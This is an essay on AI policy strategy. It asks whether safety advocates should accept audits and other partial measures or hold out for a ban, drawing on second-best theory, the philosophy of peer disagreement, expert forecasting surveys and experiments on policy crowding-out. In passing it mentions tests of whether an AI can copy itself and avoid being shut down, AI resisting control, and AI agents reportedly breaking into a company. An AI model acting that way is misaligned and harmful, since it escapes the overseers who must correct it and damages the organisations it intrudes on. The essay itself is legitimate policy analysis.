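Economists have a general reason to doubt that a step toward the best policy always helps. In their 1956 theory of the second best, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster argued that if we cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may leave us worse off. The textbook example is a monopolist whose factory pollutes. The best outcome would include both competition and clean air. But the monopolist keeps prices high and sells less, so it also pollutes less. If the government breaks up the monopoly and does nothing about pollution, output and pollution both rise, and the extra pollution may do more harm than the lower prices do good.

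Something similar could happen to a plan that buys time. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, why companies couldn't fix each problem in a month or two as it came up. He answered that researchers would probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes start over with a different design. Safe methods may also take longer. He thinks three months is absurdly short and is not sure that a decade would be enough. Under Greenblatt's Plan C, by contrast, a leading company would use a lead of only two to nine months for safety work. If Kokotajlo is right, a law that delays each model by a few weeks for an audit adds very little safety on its own.

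A delay can also be dangerous. Kokotajlo points out that companies would keep accumulating computing power during the slowdown. If the deal then collapsed, they would race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much as they had when it began, and might reach superintelligence much faster. If the agreement breaks down, his plan requires countries to destroy the data centers built since it began. A weaker bargain that slowed research but dropped that condition could be worse than no bargain. One reader of *AI 2040* preferred to restrict the supply of computing power from the start, and guessed that this alone might often gain 15 to 30 years.

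Slowing only one country might have the same problem, since a less careful rival could take the lead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow both. If he is wrong, an American slowdown would meet one condition for safety and make another harder to meet.

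The theory implies that how closely a half-measure resembles the full policy doesn't show whether it helps, though it doesn't imply that half-measures usually backfire. Advocates therefore have to work out what each half-measure would do without the rest of the plan. Incident reports do well by that standard, because it is hard to see how they would make a race faster.

Kokotajlo himself supports partial measures. His team gives its international plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. In the meantime, he wants governments to track advanced chips, protect whistleblowers and limit how much computing power companies use for research. One version of that limit would reserve 80 percent of a company's computing power for serving customers. Unlike an audit, this rule would slow research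 directly.

### When a cure for one danger worsens another

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about compromise between people who disagree about what AI will be like. They write that compromise is a "natural inclination in policymaking" but is "unlikely to work" here. They expect humans to stay in control of AI, and worry most about people who use it to commit terrorism, undermine democracy or enrich themselves at others' expense. Safety advocates who fear superintelligence worry about a different danger.

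Their reason is that some measures against one danger increase the other. Nonproliferation, which limits how many people can get powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence. Governments could require licences, restrict chip exports or ban the release of models that anyone can download. But this would leave the technology with a few large companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor think concentrated power is one of the main dangers. They would rather spread AI widely so that more people can defend themselves with it, but doing so could make a superintelligence impossible to contain.

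A compromise could combine the disadvantages of both sides' policies. For example, a law might license a dozen companies to build the most advanced systems but let anyone download models that are a year older. The dozen companies would face little competition at the frontier, and a dangerous model would be out of anyone's control a year after it appeared, so neither side would get the protection it wanted.

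Barnett and Scher explain why the worried side can't simply accept the other approach. They are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the defenders of the normal-technology view reply that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint and fails all at once if that is lost, whereas many separate defenses can survive the loss of one.

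Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about concentration works better against licences than against a complete ban. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid everyone, including the largest companies, from building superintelligence, so it would not give those companies a monopoly. Enforcing the ban would still require central control, which Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

They think both sides could support some measures. They call transparency "unconditionally helpful" and say that it requires no compromise between worldviews, although lawmakers still have to balance the industry's interests against everyone else's. They also hope for agreement on early warning systems, technical expertise in government, reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. They think compromise is healthy in research funding, because governments can pay for studies of both kinds of danger.

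These shared measures look much like the milder half of the safety advocates' list. Someone who fears superintelligence wants incident reports because they may reveal an AI that resists control, and the same reports reveal the fraud and cyberattacks that others fear. Audits are probably a shared measure too, at least if they apply only to the largest developers and so do not keep small competitors out. Open release of powerful models is not a shared measure. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage it for now and stay ready to change course, but they acknowledge that nobody can control how such models spread after release. Someone who fears superintelligence therefore has good reason to make open release one of the points on which she will not compromise.

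### Radical optionality

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the shared measures for a world where experts never agree. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, build a complete strategy from similar measures. They think AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, but that nobody knows how. Because governments take years to hire experts and set up secure ways to handle information, Winter and Bullock want them to start now and hold off on strict rules until the need is clear. The strategy is radical because they would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify the expense.

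Their list includes better pay for experts, protection of models against theft, and reporting requirements followed by audits and then government testing. They expect these to cost companies very little. For example, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. They also want regulators to be able to update definitions, which can quickly become outdated. California's bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

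Winter and Bullock think an international ban on advanced AI development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. But they tell people who want a ban to support the measures Winter and Bullock propose while continuing to campaign for more. This advice assumes, without showing it, that *q* in the worked example will not fall much. When they argue against hasty preemption, they warn that regulation is hard to change once it is in place, and point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A weak audit law could be just as hard to replace.

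Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers for the government, which many safety advocates would rank near the top. They say such powers were long a central focus of writing on AI governance because a runaway system would require fast action. But the same powers would let an administration punish companies it dislikes, and they think the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic shows this happening. The power to stop an AI system may therefore make people safer under restrained officials but less safe under vindictive ones, as the theory of the second best would suggest.

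If early measures do most of the good, leaving out the stop power loses little. The omission matters far more to someone with threshold beliefs, for whom information is useful only if it leads somebody to stop the dangerous project. For that to happen, auditors must notice the danger, officials must believe them, and the government must act in time. Suppose each step has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The audits would then lead to a halt one time in eight, and if a halt removed 15 points of risk, they would reduce risk by about 1.9 points on average. If Congress first had to debate and pass a stop power, the chance of acting in time might be one in ten, and the average reduction would be less than 0.4 points. An advocate who holds this view should be willing to accept much less frequent audits in exchange for including a usable stop power, with limits on its abuse,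 in the same bill.

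## How much should the other side's disbelief count?

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent usually knows that well-informed people put it below 1 percent. She might compromise with them for two reasons. They may be right, in which case she should lower her estimate. She may also owe them respect as fellow citizens, which could lead her to accept less than she wants even if she still thinks they are wrong.

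An advocate who still puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent but settles for audits out of respect for the other side is compromising, because she is giving up something she wants. If she had changed her mind about the risk, she would give up nothing by asking for a milder law.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence about a question and are equally good at judging it. In a well-known example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill. Each works out the shares in their head, as they have often done before with equal success. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely. Neither can settle the matter by citing their own arithmetic, because the disagreement is about whether that arithmetic is right.

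Adam Elga defends a general version of this, known as the equal weight view. It starts from how likely you thought you were, before hearing your friend's answer, to be right if the two of you disagreed. For true peers that probability is 50 percent, and learning that you do disagree should not raise it. Otherwise you could count every disagreement as your friend's mistake and conclude, after enough of them, that you were the better judge.

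Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent chance of some event. One person reads it correctly and says 10, while the other misreads it and says 90. Under equal weight, both should move to 50, although one of them made no mistake. Kelly treats a peer's opinion as one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, so the person who read the evidence correctly should move less. That seems right, but it is hard to apply, because the person who said 90 also thinks he read the evidence correctly.

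Elga limits his equal weight view to people who consider each other peers. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each already has reasons to doubt the other's judgment on the whole subject. They don't consider each other peers, and the view doesn't require them to move to a middle position. In the same way, someone who expects extinction probably also thinks that AI will improve quickly, that nobody can reliably give it the right goals, and that companies will cut corners, while a skeptic may reject all three.

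Anyone can use this excuse, including cranks. Christensen therefore asks people to assess an opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. A safety advocate cannot dismiss a skeptic just because he is skeptical, but she can consider his forecasting record, how long he has studied the subject, and whether he is paid to hold his opinion, and he can judge her on the same grounds.

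### What forecasters and researchers believe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried to measure the disagreement. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament the institute held from June through October 2022 for specialists in various dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for the median AI specialist.

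Neither group's judgment was clearly reliable. Forty-two percent of the specialists had attended meetups of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. FRI later checked some of the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. This makes the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk somewhat less reassuring, though people can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it will not kill everyone.

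In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. They read background material, talked online and on video calls, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The median skeptic spent about 80 hours on this over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, fell from 25 to 20 percent. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

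The journalist Dylan Matthews reasonably concluded that the disagreement did not come from the two sides failing to hear each other's arguments. They also disagreed little about the next few years. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to such a question could be expected to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap.

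Much of the gap came from general beliefs about how the world changes. The skeptics expected society to change slowly and people to adapt, and they wanted strong evidence for a claim as extraordinary as extinction. The worried group found it hard to see how humans would stay in charge of far more capable systems. The groups came much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including major falls in population or well-being, with a median of 30 percent among the skeptics and 40 percent among the worried group. 80,000 Hours notes in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. They disagree with the worried side partly about how much time there is to prepare.

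AI Impacts, a research group, found a similar division when it interviewed five relatively optimistic researchers. They expected AI to improve gradually, and several expected people to fix problems as they appeared. MIRI, by contrast, tended to expect a fast transition in which developers patched over problems and carried on. The interviewer wondered if economists or sociologists could better predict whether companies would stop to repair a faulty system, since that isn't really a question about computer science. So an AI researcher's technical knowledge may not make her a better judge of the whole question than a historian of industrial accidents. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, also traces the disagreement over extinction largely to different beliefs about causes, such as whether a complex system does what its designers intend.

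Both Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) projects took place before most of the systems that worry people today existed. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest figures from FRI's panel of AI experts, surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The median estimate is 2 percent if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Much of the dispute over danger is therefore about how fast AI will advance.

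A median forecast doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in all their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

AI Impacts surveys a larger group, people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 percent. About half the researchers put the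 chance at 10 percent or more, and about a quarter at 25 percent or more.

Only about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and it thinks researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because they publish less than they used to. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that in the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could name anything. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since a person could give extinction a 10 percent chance and still think fraud is the more pressing problem.

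Some well-informed people put the risk much higher than these medians. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

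Some skeptics are just as close to the subject. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the extinction arguments "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). He suspects that AI companies like them because they help with recruiting. That would be a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it would not show that they are wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can test such predictions. In the same report, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explains why designing a lethal virus is much easier than making one. Xing's objection is the most useful of the three because it concerns a specific step and a worried person can answer it.

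You can easily find a group that agrees with you. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median estimate of the risk was between 40 and 60 percent before the event. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI and extinction. Palisade's interviewees came partly through its own contacts and included a disproportionate number of safety researchers.

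An advocate who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent is far above the median of every broad group surveyed. Unless she has an independent reason to think those people unreliable, she should probably lower her estimate. A skeptic at 0.1 percent is about as far out of line in the other direction and should raise his. The surveys give neither of them a reason to adopt the other's number. The surveys are also a little old, since AI Impacts and FRI both collected their answers before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

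### Averaging beliefs does not average policies

Suppose a worried advocate at 50 percent and a skeptic at 0.5 percent treat each other as peers. They still have to choose how to combine their estimates. The ordinary average is about 25 percent, but many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The advocate's odds are 1 to 1, and the skeptic's are 1 to 199. The product of these odds is about 0.005, and its square root is about 0.071, or odds of 1 to 14, which is a chance of about 6.6 percent.

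A hypothetical ban on superintelligence shows what each number would justify. The ban removes three-quarters of the risk to eight billion people but delays new medicine by ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If the medicine would have prevented one death in six, the delay would result in 100 million deaths. If it would have prevented every death, the delay would result in 600 million.

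| Chance of extinction | Lives the ban saves on average | Worth 100 million lives? | Worth 600 million lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (advocate) | 3 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 25% (ordinary average) | 1.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 6.6% (average of odds) | 400 million | Yes | No |
| 0.5% (skeptic) | 30 million | No | No |

The medians from FRI's 2023 project, 20 and 0.12 percent, average to 10 percent by the ordinary method and 1.7 percent by the geometric one. If the ban leads to the loss of 100 million lives, the advocate gets her whole policy under either average and the skeptic gets none of his, though the ban breaks even at almost exactly 1.7 percent. If it leads to the loss of 600 million, the answer depends on which average they use.

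Neither method is neutral, because the ordinary average depends almost entirely on the worried person's estimate, while the geometric average depends heavily on how many zeros the skeptic happens to put in his. If the skeptic changed his estimate from 0.5 percent to 0.0005 percent, the ordinary average would stay at about 25 percent, but the geometric average would drop from 6.6 to about 0.2 percent. People are very bad at estimates that small. In FRI's work on its tournament, the general public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million when the question was asked differently.

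The case for a cheap measure depends much less on all this. Suppose an audit law would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If that risk is 50 percent, the law would save 400 million lives on average. If it is 0.5 percent, the law would still save 4 million. A skeptic who accepts those figures should support the law, without raising his estimate of the risk, unless its drawbacks outweigh saving 4 million lives. He may also expect smaller disasters. In FRI's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median AI expert gave 62 percent.

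AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers shows that people's beliefs about extinction risk only loosely determine the policies they favor. About half of the researchers put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 10 percent or more, yet when asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster than now, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which over half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, so it is hard to say how far.

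A single probability also doesn't show how much anyone knows about the risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that policymakers weigh the evidence for a danger separately from the evidence against it. The two weights need not add up to 100 percent. Suppose an analyst assigns 10 percent of the weight to evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe and 40 percent to evidence that it won't. The remaining 50 percent is ignorance, so the chance of catastrophe lies somewhere between 10 and 60 percent. A second analyst might be confident that the chance is near 25 percent. The first analyst has far more reason to pay for audits and research that would narrow the range.

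Bengio argues for precaution and wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He agrees with the skeptics that experts disagree and that humility is the proper response, but he thinks humility favors going slowly. This is a good argument against racing ahead, but it doesn't settle how much delay is justified. If nobody can ever supply the evidence he wants, a temporary halt would become permanent.

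### What respect requires

Suppose the advocate has listened to everyone and still puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent. In a 2005 article on abortion, Simon May, the philosopher whose rule about concessions on racial equality came up earlier, argued that disagreement gives people only pragmatic reasons to compromise. On his view, she may settle for less to avoid losing or to keep the peace, but she has no principled reason to support a law she thinks worse merely because other people think it better.

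May considers the usual reasons for compromise. If someone's opponents have good arguments, she should change her mind, but then she is correcting her view rather than compromising. If she owes them respect, she can show it by giving them honest reasons, listening to theirs and accepting the result of a fair vote. None of this obliges her to vote for a measure in between. May thinks writers such as Gutmann and Thompson, who connect compromise with mutual respect, would need to show why these courtesies are not enough.

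Daniel Weinstock replied in 2013 that there are principled reasons to compromise. One is that a compromise can express respect for people whose judgment we have reason to think is as good as our own. Another is that real democracies fall short of their ideals. For example, an electoral system may give a party with slightly more than half the votes nearly all the power. By making concessions it could avoid, the winning party can give the losers some of the influence a fairer system would have given them.

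Weinstock's second reason applies more to the powerful than to the weak. It could apply to the Democrats in the new Congress, who might be tempted to ignore everyone who voted against them, and equally to companies that bought influence over AI law with campaign money. It applies little to a small group of safety advocates who have never been able to impose anything.

Klemens Kappel (2018) argues more generally that how a policy treats the people who disagree with it partly determines how good it is overall. A law that most citizens can accept has an advantage over an otherwise slightly better law that is widely resented. Disagreement can therefore change which policy is best overall, even for someone who hasn't changed her mind about the original question. May could answer that a person who supports the policy she thinks best overall isn't compromising. That objection is partly about the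 word "compromise", since she would still vote for a law that she would have opposed if everyone had agreed with her.

Kappel seems to be right that acceptance counts for something, but it has to be weighed against everything else. It could easily justify auditing companies less often or giving them longer to comply. For someone who thinks a ban would save three billion lives on average, other people's dislike of it cannot come close to outweighing those lives, so if she accepts audits instead, it will be because she cannot get the ban.

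May, Weinstock and Kappel were also writing mostly about moral disagreement, whereas people who argue over AI disagree largely about facts. Suppose an engineer believes a bridge will collapse and the drivers believe it is sound. They all want to get home alive. She does not disrespect the drivers' values by asking the city to close the bridge, and it would make no sense to leave one lane open out of respect for their opinion. But her certainty does not entitle her to close it herself, and the city has to decide whose inspection to trust.

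But some of the AI dispute is moral. People who agree about the odds may disagree about how much risk to accept to cure disease, or whether to give extra weight to future generations. The advocate has no special expertise on these questions, so she has more reason to heed her fellow citizens' views here than in disputes about the odds.

### What a convinced minority may demand

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley discuss this problem for longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people who will live in the far future. Since there could be trillions of such people, the view can imply that we should accept extreme hardship now for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot adopt that policy, because most of its citizens would reject the sacrifice.

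Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't need to rest on longtermism. Governments already weigh the costs of safety rules against the lives they save, and American agencies commonly approve rules that cost around $10 million per life saved. Shulman and Thornley describe a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. With about 340 million people in the United States, that reduction would save 340,000 American lives on average, at less than $1.2 million each. Ordinary citizens could support the package for their own sake and their children's. They think such a policy would achieve nearly as much as a strictly longtermist one.

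Their argument limits the reasons an advocate may ask a government to act on, but it does not rule out drastic measures. The ban in the table above passes their kind of test at a probability of 50 percent, counting only people now alive. But a government using cost-benefit analysis would need a probability, and it has no reason to adopt the advocate's over everyone else's. She cannot reasonably demand that officials act on a number they have considered and rejected, but she can insist that they make a serious estimate, publish it and say what would change it. She can also try to persuade them that their estimate is too low.

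Miotti (2025) of ControlAI asks for much more. *Taking control*, his paper addressed to the governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power used to train any model. The limit would be 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about the scale of the original ChatGPT, which the leading models passed long ago. Only a single international institution could exceed it. Companies building large systems below the limit would have to show that the systems were safe before going ahead, as the builders of a nuclear plant must.

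He does not accept that he speaks for a minority. He cites 2023 polls in which 82 percent of respondents preferred to slow AI down and 74 percent thought policy should prevent it from reaching superhuman abilities. ControlAI and another advocacy group published those polls, and respondents give up nothing by saying they would like AI to slow down. Still, a majority may well want restrictions, even though only a minority in every broad survey expects extinction. An advocate does not have to persuade the public that her estimate is right to win its support for a strict law.

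Making companies prove their systems safe might get around the disagreement, because the public could decide how much risk to tolerate and developers would have to show they had met that standard. The result would depend almost entirely on which standard the public chose. If voters chose one in a million, even the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent, which covered all AI through 2100, would be 1,200 times too high. The skeptics could object that their estimate was only a guess, and that no one could prove so small a risk for any new technology. The rule would then work as a ban, and citizens should know that before they vote for it.

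An advocate who loses a vote can keep campaigning, refuse to work on the technology and urge others to refuse. If she concludes that the stakes permit her to deceive voters or use force, she has to consider who else could use the same reasoning to justify doing so.

### When both sides claim catastrophe

Accelerationists also believe that enormous harm will follow if they lose. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm helped launch Leading the Future, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that the free world may not survive if China gets it first.

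So both sides would hold firm under a rule of never compromising when the stakes are catastrophic. The safety advocate would reject any law that allowed superintelligence, and an accelerationist who believes Andreessen would reject any law that delayed it, including the audits that both might otherwise accept. We cannot use the rule to decide which of them is right, because each applies it to their own beliefs.

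If both sides refuse to compromise, the accelerationist usually gains more, because companies carry on building without a federal law. A safety advocate who defends mutual refusal is therefore defending a stalemate that usually favors her opponents. The exception is a bill that would mainly preempt state laws, since blocking it leaves those laws in force.

She may answer that delaying medicine would be a terrible loss, but humanity would survive it and get the cures later, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. Bengio similarly argues that even a doubled lifespan is not worth a chance of everyone dying. This reply is strong if the chance is substantial. At 0.01 percent, the expected loss from extinction would be 800,000 lives, or about five days of deaths from all causes, and a skeptic could reasonably prefer the medicine. The reply is also weaker against Aschenbrenner, because a dictatorship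 that controlled superintelligence might last indefinitely, so the catastrophe he fears could be as permanent as extinction.

The evidence on that danger does not clearly support moving fast. In 2026, FRI asked its experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected that number to stay about the same. But if AI improved rapidly, the experts gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies on the list would also become authoritarian, partly because AI makes surveillance and repression easier. Someone who wants to move fast to protect democracy from China has to weigh that risk against any advantage of speed.

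Anyone who makes these replies is comparing the size, likelihood and permanence of particular harms, and is no longer relying on the rule. An advocate who expects extinction may still conclude she should refuse a given bill, but she will have to defend her estimates to people who have their own.

She could also choose a rule she would be content for her opponents to follow. The earlier list of terms to refuse, which rules out deals that nobody could later undo, comes fairly close. An accelerationist could adopt it too. He would reject a treaty that banned advanced AI forever and could not be amended, but he could accept a five-year halt that Congress had to vote to renew.

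## Do partial agreements lead further, stall, or lend approval?

If Congress passes an audit law in 2027, that could make a ban on superintelligence easier or harder to pass in 2030. In the worked example, taking the audits first was the better strategy unless it cut the chance of a later ban from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Psychologists have tested whether small measures reduce support for large ones, and governments have signed partial agreements that later grew or stalled. Both kinds of evidence help show how large the effect might be.

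### How a first step can help or hurt

A law that requires incident reports needs officials to read them. Those officials learn how AI companies work, and Congress could later give them stronger powers without first building an agency. The reported data can also change behavior by itself. *Behavioral Science in the Administrative State* (Sunstein, 2023) cites research on American facilities that had to start reporting their carbon dioxide emissions. Their emission rates fell by 7 to 11 percent, although the rule required no cuts. A first step can also create supporters, such as auditing firms that make money from the law and will defend it.

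A partial agreement can do harm in three ways. People may think someone has dealt with the problem and stop asking for more. The agreement may lock in a weak policy by restricting what later lawmakers can do or by strengthening companies that will oppose the next step. It may also lend approval to the activity it regulates, so that a company can answer its critics by pointing to a clean audit.

American cigarette law shows how a compromise can lock in weak rules. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission planned to require health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. Congress instead passed a law in 1965 that required a mild warning on packs and barred the commission and the states from requiring one in advertisements until mid-1969. As that bar ran out, regulators revived their plans, and Congress responded with a stronger warning and a ban on cigarette advertising on television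 and radio. But it also barred the states, with no end date, from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this clause blocked some lawsuits by smokers. The temporary bar delayed stronger rules for a few years, while the one with no end date lasted for decades. AI safety advocates who are asked to accept federal preemption of state laws therefore have good reason to care whether it expires.

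### Experiments on crowding out

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested the satisfaction effect in six experiments published in 2019. They asked people to imagine that they were policymakers deciding whether to impose a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions. Some could choose only between the tax and doing nothing. Others could also choose a nudge (a policy that steers people without forbidding anything) that would enroll households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. This second group could adopt both policies.

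In the first experiment, with 201 participants, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only option, and 55 percent did when the nudge was also available.

| What participants considered | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and green nudge | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated with more people | 72% | 63% |
| The same, with the tax's costs to households spelled out | 46% | 38% |
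| Costs spelled out again, in a new sample | 45% | 26% |
| Costs spelled out, but with a nudge about retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school, asked about one policy and then the other | 76% | 59% |

The drops in the second and third rows were small enough that chance could explain them. People seem to have treated the green nudge as a substitute for the carbon tax. They were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once, because the retirement nudge had no effect on support for the tax. The policy graduates reacted much like everyone else, although more than half had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

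The last experiment tested two messages that might restore support for the tax. Among participants who considered the nudge first, 60 percent supported the tax, compared with 70 percent of those who considered the tax first. Telling people that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions brought support for the tax back up to 72 percent, and telling them that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes brought it to 73 percent. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the nudge, which stayed around 80 percent.

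In an experiment with 1,208 participants, 61 percent of those asked about the carbon tax first supported it, compared with 43 percent of those asked about the nudge first. Support for the nudge was about 85 percent in either order. If people respond to AI policy similarly, an advocate who asks for a ban before asking for audits should lose little support for the audits.

Sunstein, who helped popularize nudges, thinks these results reveal almost nothing about government. He writes that he has worked on well over 2,000 regulations and knows of no case where a measure aimed at individuals stopped a broader reform. In his experience, officials who favor fuel economy labels also tend to favor fuel economy mandates, and a small measure may alert them to a problem that needs a stronger response. Countries that tried to persuade people to stop smoking, for example, also taxed cigarettes and restricted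 smoking in public places.

His experience is valuable, but he could easily have missed the effect. An official sees the proposals that reach his desk, and crowding out would mostly prevent proposals from getting that far. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues suggest in *Costly Distractions* that individual and systemic solutions compete for the limited attention of the public and policymakers. Chater (2023) adds in *Where next behavioral public policy* that corporations have long promoted weak measures aimed at individuals, presumably hoping that people will accept them in place of systemic change. Sunstein doubts that such campaigns explain why the United States has no carbon tax, and he thinks behavioral scientists' enthusiasm for individual measures would be unlikely to make a list of 100 reasons why broader reforms have not happened.

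Two larger experiments found a weaker effect than Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein did, though they tested something slightly different. In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) had some participants tick off the things they already did to save energy, then asked about a carbon tax in their state. In the first study, with about 3,200 people, ticking the list slightly reduced support for a tax described as a cost to individuals but had no detectable effect on support for the same tax described as a cost to industry.

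In the second study, with about 1,600 people, 50 percent of those who didn't see the list supported the tax, compared with 45 percent of those who completed it, a difference that chance could explain. A third group completed the list and also wrote about how their actions related to their values, identity and view of how people should live, and 57 percent of them supported the tax. Pooling both studies, the researchers still found that completing the list without the writing slightly reduced support.

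Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed this research and concluded that small steps can crowd out support for larger ones, but that the effect is often small and can be avoided. She recommends telling people how little a small step will achieve and presenting it as part of a larger goal. It also helps if the small step clearly resembles the large one. She describes a similar problem with geoengineering, which is deliberate interference with the climate, such as spraying particles into the air to cool the planet. Learning about geoengineering can reduce people's support for cutting emissions, but telling them that it cannot solve climate change alone reduces or removes that effect.

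None of these experiments was about AI, but their results are partly reassuring for AI policy. Audits and bans both impose costs mainly on companies, and Sparkman and colleagues found no crowding out when industry paid. The remedy is also easy, since an advocate can support audits while saying that they will not prevent extinction. According to Soares, the supporters of SB 1047 made the mistake that Raimi warns against.

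The size of the effect is harder to apply, because support among voters is different from the chance that a law passes. In a close referendum, a fall from 52 to 48 percent can turn a win into a loss, while in Congress a much larger fall in public support might not change any votes. The largest drop in the table, from 45 to 26 percent, cut support by about two-fifths, well short of the four-fifths fall in a ban's chances that would have made standing firm the better strategy.

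### What climate policy suggests about sequence

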